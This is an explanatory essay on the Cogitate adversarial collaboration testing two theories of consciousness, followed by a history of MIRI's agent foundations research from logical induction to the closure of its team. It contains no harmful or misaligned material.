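Supporters of the two theories met in Seattle in March 2018. Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led what became the Cogitate Consortium, with money from the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

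The rivals could not test IIT by measuring phi, because nobody can calculate it for a brain. The calculation requires finding the cut that makes the least difference to the system, and even the 302 neurons of a nematode worm can be divided into two groups in 2³⁰¹ − 1 ways, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰. They therefore tested what each theory's supporters say about where and when conscious activity occurs. IIT's supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the brain, whereas the workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role.

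Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the predictions and the design in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The theorists approved the criteria for passing and failing, then left the experiments to neutral teams. The separation was not quite complete. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, ARC-COGITATE's own history of the project, lists Boly as head of the Wisconsin site, though other people collected the data there.

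*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2025, reports the results from 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which locates activity well but is slow. They recorded another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is faster but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which are fast and precise but cover only part of the brain. For the first two methods, the teams used a third of the usable data to refine their analysis and tested the predictions on the rest.

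Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they looked for a particular face and a particular object, and in others for a particular letter and a particular letter-like shape, so each kind of picture was irrelevant to the task in some blocks. The researchers could therefore look for brain activity that accompanied a picture whether or not it was relevant. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people had seen the irrelevant pictures.

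### What passed and what failed

The first prediction concerned where the brain holds the content of an experience. A program using data from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time from activity at the back of the brain and about 70% from prefrontal activity, compared with 50% for guessing. Both theories allowed for this. But the workspace theory also required prefrontal activity to show which way a face was pointing, since participants could see that too. The electrodes and MRI detected no such information there. With MEG data, accuracy was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and the signal may have leaked from areas further back. IIT also predicted that adding prefrontal data would not improve the program's accuracy, and it didn't, though IIT's supporters had not treated this as a critical test.

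The second prediction was that, if IIT is correct, activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience does. Activity at 25 of the 657 electrodes there tracked how long the picture stayed on screen. This was enough for IIT to pass, because the agreed criteria required the pattern for only one feature of the picture. But only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded specifically to faces showed it, and information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second even when the face stayed on screen.

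The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, with little in between. Many prefrontal electrodes showed the first burst, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair. A looser search found one electrode with both bursts, though they came earlier than predicted. The same analysis found the pair at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it could detect the pattern.

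The third prediction concerned connections between brain areas. IIT predicted that areas specialised for faces or objects would stay in rhythm with the earliest visual areas for as long as the picture lasted. The workspace theory predicted that they would briefly fall into rhythm with the prefrontal cortex. Both predictions failed on the measure the rivals had agreed on. Another measure, which compares the strength of activity instead of its rhythm, showed brief connections with the prefrontal cortex, but the connections with early visual areas were shorter than IIT predicted. These results are weaker evidence because the second analysis was exploratory. IIT's failure is also less certain than it looks, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

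Ferrante and colleagues thought the missing sustained rhythm was the most direct challenge to IIT and the missing second burst was the most serious challenge to the workspace theory. They declined to name a winner and left each camp to publish its own interpretation.

### How each side read the results

Boly, a proponent of IIT, said in 2023 that the results supported IIT's claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness and that the prefrontal cortex isn't necessary. On this reading, the study could have failed to find the connections IIT predicted because it had too few electrodes in early visual areas.

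In *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Earlier experiments had suggested that the prefrontal cortex matters only when people report what they see, but in this experiment it responded to pictures that nobody had to report. He attributed the missing information about orientation to coarse measurements, since recordings from single neurons in monkeys have found detailed visual information in that region. He also argued that IIT had passed an easy test. Visual neurons can respond to a picture even under general anaesthesia, so any physiologist would expect some of them to stay active while it is on screen.

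Dehaene's explanation of the missing second burst is more contentious. He now says the burst was not a core prediction, and that participants probably became aware of each picture briefly and then thought about something else, without noticing it disappear. Ferrante and colleagues found the burst's absence especially surprising because replacing a picture with a blank screen clearly changes what someone experiences. The original plan gives both sides some support. It included the prediction that a second burst would occur if people consciously detected the disappearance, but it also listed the absence of a burst as a challenge to the theory. The memory test can't resolve the disagreement, because someone can remember a face she was aware of for only a fifth of a second.

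Dehaene, Melloni and two colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up experiment, which Dehaene described in February 2026. When people do two tasks at almost the same moment, the second usually takes longer, as if both had to pass through a bottleneck. Participants made decisions about sounds while Cogitate's pictures appeared and disappeared. They were slower when a picture had just appeared, even if it was irrelevant, but its disappearance had very little effect. This fits Dehaene's account, but a supporter of IIT could answer that the delay shows only how long the picture occupied the bottleneck, and that the experience of it may have lasted longer.

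### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its main results in New York in June 2023. At the event, Koch conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Some press coverage presented IIT as the winner, or as the field's leading theory. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, this angered the neuroscientist Megan Peters, because dozens of theories exist, and her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest.

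In September 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the theory had received more attention than it deserved and that Cogitate had not tested IIT's fundamental claims. They also objected to the theory's implications. If any system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be conscious to a small degree (The New York Times, 2025). The Conversation warned that the dispute could do the field lasting damage.

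The argument resumed in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025) argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the charge exposed a crisis among their critics, most of whom assume that consciousness depends on carrying out the right computations. Their reply also said the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examined the charge and tried to draw positive lessons from the dispute.

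A theory can be scientific even if people can't test everything it implies. General relativity describes the inside of black holes, where nobody could report back from. Physicists take the description seriously because the same equations correctly predict things they can observe, such as Mercury's orbit. IIT's supporters could make a similar argument if they showed that phi rises and falls with what people report experiencing. A simpler measure that IIT inspired, the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, does distinguish awake people from people under many anaesthetics, but other theories can explain this too. Cogitate didn't test the core of IIT, as the critics rightly said, or the core of the workspace theory, but that doesn't make IIT pseudoscience.

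The dispute also shows a limit of the method. Dehaene and Tononi had agreed on what would count against their theories, but their agreement didn't bind Lau, Peters or anyone else who thought it was the wrong test.

### Later collaborations

Cogitate is one of several such projects, but the others have so far produced more plans than results. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* notes that Cogitate was the only project in its funding programme to have published findings. Dehaene said in February 2026 that it had published only one of its two experiments. The unpublished experiment compares pictures that people notice with pictures they miss because their attention is elsewhere. This addresses one of Dehaene's complaints about the first experiment, which couldn't separate conscious from unconscious activity because it had no unseen pictures.

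Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from single neurons much more freely in animals than in people, and these recordings might show whether Dehaene is right about the coarse measurements. But a mouse can't say what it experienced, so the researchers need further assumptions about which of its behaviours indicate consciousness.

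Another project, Intrepid, compares IIT with two other theories. One of them, active inference, holds that brains predict their sensations and act to test or fulfil those predictions. Intrepid's *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of a claim more central to IIT than those Cogitate tested. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, a small region with no light receptors, and the brain has different connections for that part of the visual field. IIT implies that connections shape the experience of space even when the neurons are silent, so distances across the blind spot should look distorted. Few other theories predict this, so a clear result either way would be more informative than finding activity in visual areas.

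An experiment that suits one theory may be a poor test of another. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a different Intrepid study, explains that theories an experiment doesn't directly target often need extra assumptions to make any prediction, so their supporters have little confidence in those predictions. Intrepid plans to combine its results using a Bayesian analysis, which can take such differences into account.

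### From a theory to a brain signal

The extra assumptions make a large difference to what a failed prediction shows. Suppose someone gives a theory's core claim a 50% chance of being true. If the claim is true and its supporters are also right about how it applies to the brain, a certain signal is sure to appear. Otherwise, the signal has a 30% chance of appearing for other reasons. Experimenters look for the signal and don't find it.

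If she was 90% sure of the link between the theory and the brain, the probability of finding no signal was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 if the core claim is true, and 0.7 if it is false. Her confidence in the core claim should fall from 50% to

0.07/(0.07 + 0.7) ≈ 9%

But if she was only 20% sure of the link, the first probability was 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and her confidence should fall only to

0.56/(0.56 + 0.7) ≈ 44%

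In the second case she can reasonably keep the theory and reject the link. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists could respond to their results this way, by changing their claims about the brain and keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core. Doing so is more embarrassing if the rival theorists approved the predictions beforehand, but their approval doesn't make the link any more certain.

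Successful predictions can be uninformative too, because rival theories often predict the same signals. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that some theories outside the study share the prefrontal prediction. An experiment can therefore count against several theories at once without showing which one researchers should prefer.

Proponents of rival theories may also mean different things by "consciousness". Someone reading in her kitchen may notice the hum of the fridge only when it stops. She wasn't conscious of the hum while she read if that means being able to report it and think about it, which philosophers call "access consciousness". But perhaps she was if it means that the hum was part of what her experience was like, which they call "phenomenal consciousness". The workspace theory explains access well, and according to the theory nothing further needs explaining, whereas IIT is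 about phenomenal experience. *Consciousness in the Brain* concludes that the leading theories differ in what they are meant to explain as well as in the mechanisms they propose.

Mudrik (2025) thinks the theories share a target, because they all try to explain the mechanisms of phenomenal experience, and this fairly describes what the theorists say they are doing. But people who agree on this target can still disagree about the fridge, and the dispute over Cogitate's second burst is similar. Dehaene thinks participants stopped experiencing a picture once they stopped thinking about it, while IIT's predictions depend on the experience lasting as long as the picture did. More electrodes wouldn't settle this, because researchers need to know when an experience ends before they can look for the activity that accompanies it. And if McGinn is right that our minds can't grasp how the brain produces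 consciousness, such experiments could at best show which activity accompanies which experience.

### Whether the effort was worthwhile

Cogitate produced little convergence, since Dehaene and Tononi both still defend their theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* doubts that the method can work for the whole field, because each project takes years, costs a great deal and covers only a few theories. Comparing 24 theories in pairs would take 276 comparisons, and the first took seven years. Projects can run at the same time and include more than two theories, but nobody is likely to pay for hundreds of them.

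It is also unclear how much of the evidence depended on the collaboration. Ferrante and colleagues say that two independent studies from 2023 with comparable methods agree with their results on how prefrontal activity changes over time, so ordinary laboratories could evidently collect such data. The collaboration's distinctive contribution was a public record of what each camp had expected. Without that record, Dehaene could have said that his theory never predicted a second burst.

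According to Nautilus, defenders of the method cite Kahneman's view that such work has value even if the rivals don't change their minds. People without a theory to protect can still learn from the failures. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The participants said the projects took more work at the start than ordinary collaborations, but that personal conflicts were minor and the results were high-quality. This is encouraging, though people who agree to work with their rivals may be unusually easy to work with, and participants aren't the best judges of whether their own project succeeded.

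The defenders' best argument is that the disagreement is now narrower. In 2018 the two camps disagreed about whether the front or the back of the brain matters for consciousness. They still do, but they have also found a smaller underlying question, whether someone goes on experiencing an unchanging picture after the first burst of prefrontal activity. Part of that question is conceptual, but part can be tested. Dehaene suggests making the disappearance of a stimulus matter to participants, for instance by having an object pass behind a screen. If people clearly notice the change and a second burst still fails to appear, he will no longer be able to attribute its absence to wandering attention.

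Researchers who disagree about agency would find it harder to use adversarial collaboration, because they can agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. To test their views this way, they would first have to derive different predictions from their definitions.

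## Deconfusion research on agency, 2014 to 2026

MIRI chose the questions about agents that it thought mattered most for building AI safely, rather than trying to derive predictions from rival definitions of agency, and paid a small group of researchers to work on them for about ten years. Its programme is a fairly direct test of whether progress on such questions can be pursued deliberately, because MIRI stated its goal in advance, explained why it expected to succeed and later published its own assessment of the results.

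### Theory before machines

MIRI released its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the agenda, which became known as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that nobody can be confident that an AI system solves a problem until somebody has stated the problem exactly.

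Soares and Fallenstein used chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method: list every possible move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best move. No computer could finish this, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games by Shannon's estimate. But his description made clear what a good move is, so programmers could judge their shortcuts against it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence in general.

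The researchers chose problems that few others were working on and where they could make progress immediately. The answers also had to help people build safe systems, rather than just capable ones, and the work had to be something people couldn't safely leave to an AI.

One problem was how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Most formal theories put the agent outside its environment and let the two exchange signals, but real systems are not so separate. Researchers once used a search program to design an oscillator, and it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Another problem concerned an AI whose goal is to make diamond. If its programmers define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms and the AI later models the world in terms of quantum physics, somebody has to work out which parts of the new model correspond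 to diamond. The agenda also covered decision theory, reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself, and uncertainty about mathematics.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but thought some of the theory must come first when mistakes can kill people. A reader of MIRI's agenda doubted that theory could come first. He expected safety and capability to develop together, and said even a primitive working system helps people think about safety.

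### A market in mathematical sentences

The work on mathematical uncertainty led to MIRI's best-known technical result. In the five-second bet on whether 8,051 is prime, ordinary probability theory can't explain why 0.4 is a better estimate than 0.9. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that it wasn't clear what would count as a solution to this problem. Since at least 1950, people had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, such as giving two statements that can't both be true probabilities that add up to no more than 1. Garrabrant and colleagues found a single criterion that implies many of these properties.

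"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a market. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 40 cents means a probability of 0.4. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proven theorems. On day *n*, for instance, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

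Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program that must choose its trades for day *n* within a number of steps limited by some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The limit rises each day, but many calculations still require more steps than it allows.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, she has spent $10 on shares that are now worth $20. After that she gains another 50 cents every day, so her winnings can grow without limit even though she never risked more than $10.

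On any day, we can value a trader's holdings in every way consistent with the proofs published so far. The trader "exploits" the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with limited computing time can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can calculate such prices. Roughly, it simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and looks each day for prices at which they can't profit as a group. This works only if each trader's orders change smoothly with prices. Otherwise there would be no stable price for the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence would be true, so traders would rush to buy, and at 50 cents it would be false, so they would rush to sell. With smooth orders, traders shift gradually from buying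 to selling as the price rises, and at some price they do neither.

### The price of a distant digit

Now suppose that each day the market has to price a claim that a particular digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues choose digits much further out than the *n*th for day *n*, because a trader would have time to calculate the *n*th. They pick the positions using a version of the function Ackermann described in 1928. The usual form of that function gives 3, 7 and 61 as the first three positions, and the fourth is far too large to write out in full. Nobody has found a shortcut for predicting such digits or proved that none exists.

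The digits look random to the traders if no rule they can use picks out a set of days on which the long-run frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Such a rule may use the market's past prices as well as the traders' own calculations.

If the digits look random in this sense, the price must approach 10 cents. If it stays at 7 cents, a trader can buy 1,000 shares for $70, and about 100 of them will pay $1 each, so she gains about $30. If it stays at 15 cents, she can sell 1,000 shares for $150 and pay out about $100, a gain of about $50. In both cases she can repeat this forever, but she has to limit how many bets she has open at once, because a bet pays only when somebody has worked out the digit.

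The price has to be about 10 cents each day, not just on average. If it alternated between 7 and 13 cents, the trader could profit by buying on the cheap days and selling on the expensive ones, because the digit 7 is equally common on both. The market has to price each claim as a one-in-ten chance until the process settles that digit, when the price goes to $0 or $1.

### Which confusion this removed

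Under logical induction, habitually giving such claims a probability of 0.9 is a mistake because somebody with limited time to think could spot the habit and make unlimited money by betting against it. People can also profit from noticing patterns before they can prove them. Suppose a series of theorems is easy to write down, but the first takes a day to prove, the second ten days and the third a hundred. A logical inductor eventually learns to give each new theorem a probability close to 1 long before its proof appears.

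This goes well beyond the correspondence principle, which requires only agreement with the ideal theory in the limit. A reasoner that gives every sentence a probability of 0 until it sees a proof ends up certain of every theorem, but the traders would ruin it by buying theorems at a price of 0. Abram Demski had published a more sophisticated method in 2012 whose probabilities also become consistent in the limit.

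But the theory gives little help to the woman with five seconds. The criterion concerns a market's behaviour over infinitely many days, so a market can set bad prices for the first million and still satisfy it. It could price "8,051 is prime" at 90 cents when she asks. She also can't use the theory to decide whether extra time to find the factors is worth £1.80. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't decide what to think about, uses its resources inefficiently and is impractical. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the result, also describes it as only a partial solution.

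MIRI made a similar assessment in 2018. It said logical induction was its first theory of how anyone could, even in principle, assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. It regarded the theory as only a hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics.

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later it gave $3.75 million, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed *Logical Induction* very favourably. One favourable review is limited evidence, but it suggests that people outside MIRI could sometimes tell when a concept had improved.

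### Software that nobody else could see

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside the first. Its researchers wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions. They hoped to find an entirely new basis for optimisation that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains AI systems by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors.

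Soares gave several reasons for optimism in 2018. MIRI had already produced results such as logical induction, and the next steps seemed to follow from the new work, so newcomers could contribute without relying as much on the founders' taste. He also thought small groups often make this kind of progress. Michael Faraday had filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions about electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. But Faraday is famous because Maxwell succeeded, so the example doesn't show how often such work succeeds, and Soares said his list of MIRI's successes was his own judgement.

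MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. It couldn't predict whether a clearer concept would help people build dangerous AI. A new concept might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, or probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew that what they said would stay private.

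MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback and more difficulty recruiting and fundraising. Polanyi would have predicted worse, since the helpers in his jigsaw puzzle analogy need to see one another's pieces. Zollman's simulations give secrecy some support, because groups that share less can take longer to abandon a good idea. But secrecy seems to have limited sharing within MIRI as well. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction* and left in 2017, wrote in 2021 that she and her colleagues were told not even to ask one another what they were working on. This is one person's account, but such a rule would remove much of the benefit of a small group.

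In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported Soares's verdict that the new project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI never published the technical details, so outsiders can't help answer this. MIRI spent about $7.7 million on all its activities in 2020, more than in any other year from 2019 to 2023.

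The verdict didn't apply to the older research on agents, which had continued in parallel and partly in public. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how we divide up a situation. A frame is a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is something the environment might do, and each cell is the world that would result. For the altered heater, the rows of one table are the thermostat's choices, and the rows of another are the thermostats its designers might have built. Garrabrant's mathematics describes how these tables relate, including when one agent is part of another. It supplies some of the conversion rules that Abel and colleagues' frames lack, but it doesn't pick out one table as correct.

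Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with an agent that is too small to model its whole world, so it may have no hypothesis that is exactly true. If it knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time, it judges each bet by the worst case. It would pay 35p for a ticket worth £1 if the coin lands heads, since even at 40% it expects to gain 5p, but it would not pay 45p.

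### MIRI gives up on its own deadline

MIRI (2024) announced in January that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. It thought it very unlikely that anyone would learn to align AI in time, and said that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that people should find ways to become smarter before trying to solve alignment.

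MIRI (2024) said in June that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. It praised the team's "stellar work" but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted such research would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Demski, who still had no funding in August, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that dealing with this decision and then looking for money and work had taken up much of his research time that year.

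By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, was moving "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. It now wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

Some readers thought MIRI had drawn the wrong conclusion. One who saw MIRI's June newsletter (2024) said a pause is useful because it gives people time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support those who would use that time on the problems it considered essential. Another, replying to the January announcement, estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar starting assumptions. A group with shared assumptions can fail at a problem it is capable of solving. Late nineteenth-century physicists all believed in absolute rest, and they spent decades looking for the ether without success because their concepts were wrong.

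That reply is fair, since MIRI's experience is weak evidence about what people with very different ideas might achieve. But the reply doesn't show that such people would do better, and anyone can defend any failed programme the same way.

People inside MIRI disagreed too. During a fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team a clear success but thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing (MIRI, 2025).

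### How the research was supposed to help

These disagreements arose partly because people had different ideas of what success would be. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) identified four arguments for MIRI's research that its defenders and critics had often confused with one another.

The most modest claim for this research is that it improves our understanding of some useful topics. Wei Dai, for example, thought that decision theory could help people foresee how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might go wrong. This claim doesn't imply that the research deserves priority over anything else.

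The second argument is that nobody can hope to align AI while badly confused about agency. Yudkowsky compared trying to do so to flying to the moon without calculus or Newton's mechanics. A clearer but still inexact theory might be enough.

The remaining arguments both require an exact theory. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it works. Wentworth has a more ambitious goal, a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, however it was built. He compares it to statistical mechanics. In principle, someone who knew how every molecule in a gas was moving could calculate its pressure, but in practice people need concepts such as temperature.

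These two goals differ in how much the theory's usefulness depends on who builds AI first. A theory that explains only a specially designed agent is of little use if companies build AI another way, as they have with large neural networks. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had promised a theory of every agent, although critics sometimes wrote as if MIRI had.

Critics objected to each argument for different reasons. Ngo suggested that machine learning research also removes confusion, perhaps more effectively. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought theories of rationality would always be too imprecise to build further theories on. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, expected good reasoning to be messy. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy pointed out that AIXI is close to the kind of theory MIRI wanted but hadn't been useful in real AI systems. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively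 Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls a later version of the agenda "highly speculative" because it requires breakthroughs on old conceptual puzzles before it can help with safety. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he feared it might help people build powerful AI sooner.

Soares and Fallenstein's reply to the point about AIXI was that Shannon's complete tree of chess moves was also impossible to use, yet it showed programmers what they were approximating. The comparison would be more convincing if logical induction had also led to useful approximations. Chess programs search a small part of Shannon's tree, but in 2018 MIRI said that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to, because its purpose was to remove confusion. This position is consistent, but it leaves the research without the most obvious test of whether it is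 helping.

### Bringing in other disciplines

After MIRI withdrew, smaller and more scattered groups continued the research. Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues worked independently, Kosoy started a laboratory for her own approach, and by 2026 people such as Wyeth were working on agency at universities.

Other organisations set out to recruit people with different starting assumptions. The Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems programme (PIBBSS), later renamed Principles of Intelligence, has run summer fellowships since 2022. It pairs researchers from fields such as biology, physics, neuroscience and economics with people who work on AI safety. The ILIAD conferences, held in Berkeley in 2024 and again in 2025, each drew more than 100 people who work on mathematical approaches to alignment. That is many more than the reader's estimate of 10 to 20, although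 most attendees are not pursuing an approach of their own.

One PIBBSS-supported project shows what this recruitment can achieve. The neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers used computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study prediction, to study language models. Suppose a source produces symbols according to which of three hidden states it is in. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle, and the point moves with every new symbol. For some sources, the points form an intricate fractal pattern. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues reported that a small language model trained only to predict the next symbol had the same pattern in its internal activity.

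"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" (2024) describes a geometric pattern in a transformer's activations that the researchers had predicted before they looked for it. The experiment could have proved the prediction wrong, and most claims about agency have not faced a test like that. But the model was very small, and a system can predict symbols without having any goals.

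### Concepts that different minds would share

Two recent results bear on the problem of finding the concept of diamond in an AI's model of the world. Both concern when minds that describe the world differently must still share a concept.

Suppose two tourists send postcards from the same city on the same day. Both write whether it rained. The first also writes whether he ate fish, and the second whether she went to the theatre. The three facts are independent, and each is as likely to be true as false.

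Wentworth and David Lorell call a hidden fact a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. Once we know the fact, reading one postcard gives us no more information about the other, and we can work out the fact from either postcard alone. Rain meets both conditions, but fish meets neither, because the second postcard doesn't mention it and knowing about it doesn't explain why the cards agree about the weather.

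An AI might predict the same postcards using hidden facts of its own. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if those facts meet the first condition, they must determine whether it rained. If the AI knew all of its hidden facts and rain was still uncertain, learning from the first card that it had rained would tell the AI something about the second card, which the first condition rules out. So the AI must have our concept of rain in some form, however strange its other concepts are.

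Real evidence is noisier than this. If one postcard in ten is wrong about the weather, a single card doesn't settle whether it rained, though reading 99 out of 100 almost certainly would. Wentworth and Lorell showed that their result still holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met. But the AI may encode the shared fact in a way people find very hard to read. It is also unclear whether a concept such as "goal" or "honesty" meets the conditions as well as rain does.

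Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on MIRI's team, reached a similar idea by thinking about how to file information. His theory, condensation, looks for a system in which anyone with a question about some of the items has to read as little as possible. For example, two postcards might each mention rain and one other fact. If we keep a full copy of each card, someone reads two facts to learn about one card but four to learn about both, though only three are different. If we put all three on a single page, someone who wants only one card has to read all three. The best system puts rain on a shared page and the other two facts on pages of their own. Learning about one card then takes two facts and learning about both takes three, the fewest possible in each case.

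The efficient filing system isolates the same concept as Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. Eisenstat also proved that any two systems that are perfect in this sense divide the information in equivalent ways. The agreement between two different definitions is encouraging, as it was when Church's and Turing's definitions of computability turned out to match. But this example is simple, and the researchers belong to the same small community, so the agreement is much weaker evidence that they have found the right concept than it was for Church and Turing.

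### Whether the concepts improved, and whether it was enough

MIRI's strongest claim to have improved a concept concerns mathematical uncertainty. The statistician I. J. Good described the problem in 1950, and philosophers and logicians returned to it several times without finding a criterion like logical induction. MIRI put the problem on its agenda in 2014, and Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction less than two years later. This is some evidence that choosing the question as a goal helped, but it isn't conclusive, because the team adapted a betting argument from the 1930s and nobody knows how soon someone else would have done the same.

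There has been less progress on the concept of an agent. Cartesian frames made it easier to describe how different boundaries relate, and natural latents and condensation may explain how agents come to share concepts. None of them settles whether a bacterium is an agent. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, still describes intelligence, agency and optimisation as "currently fairly fuzzy and undertheorized", ten years after MIRI's agenda.

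MIRI wanted to develop enough better concepts, early enough, for people to build advanced AI safely, and its leaders say it failed. Many people think the leaders are too pessimistic about how soon disaster will come, or whether it will come at all. If the leaders are wrong about that, they may have closed the team too early. A researcher who cares about agency for its own sake also doesn't have to meet MIRI's deadline.
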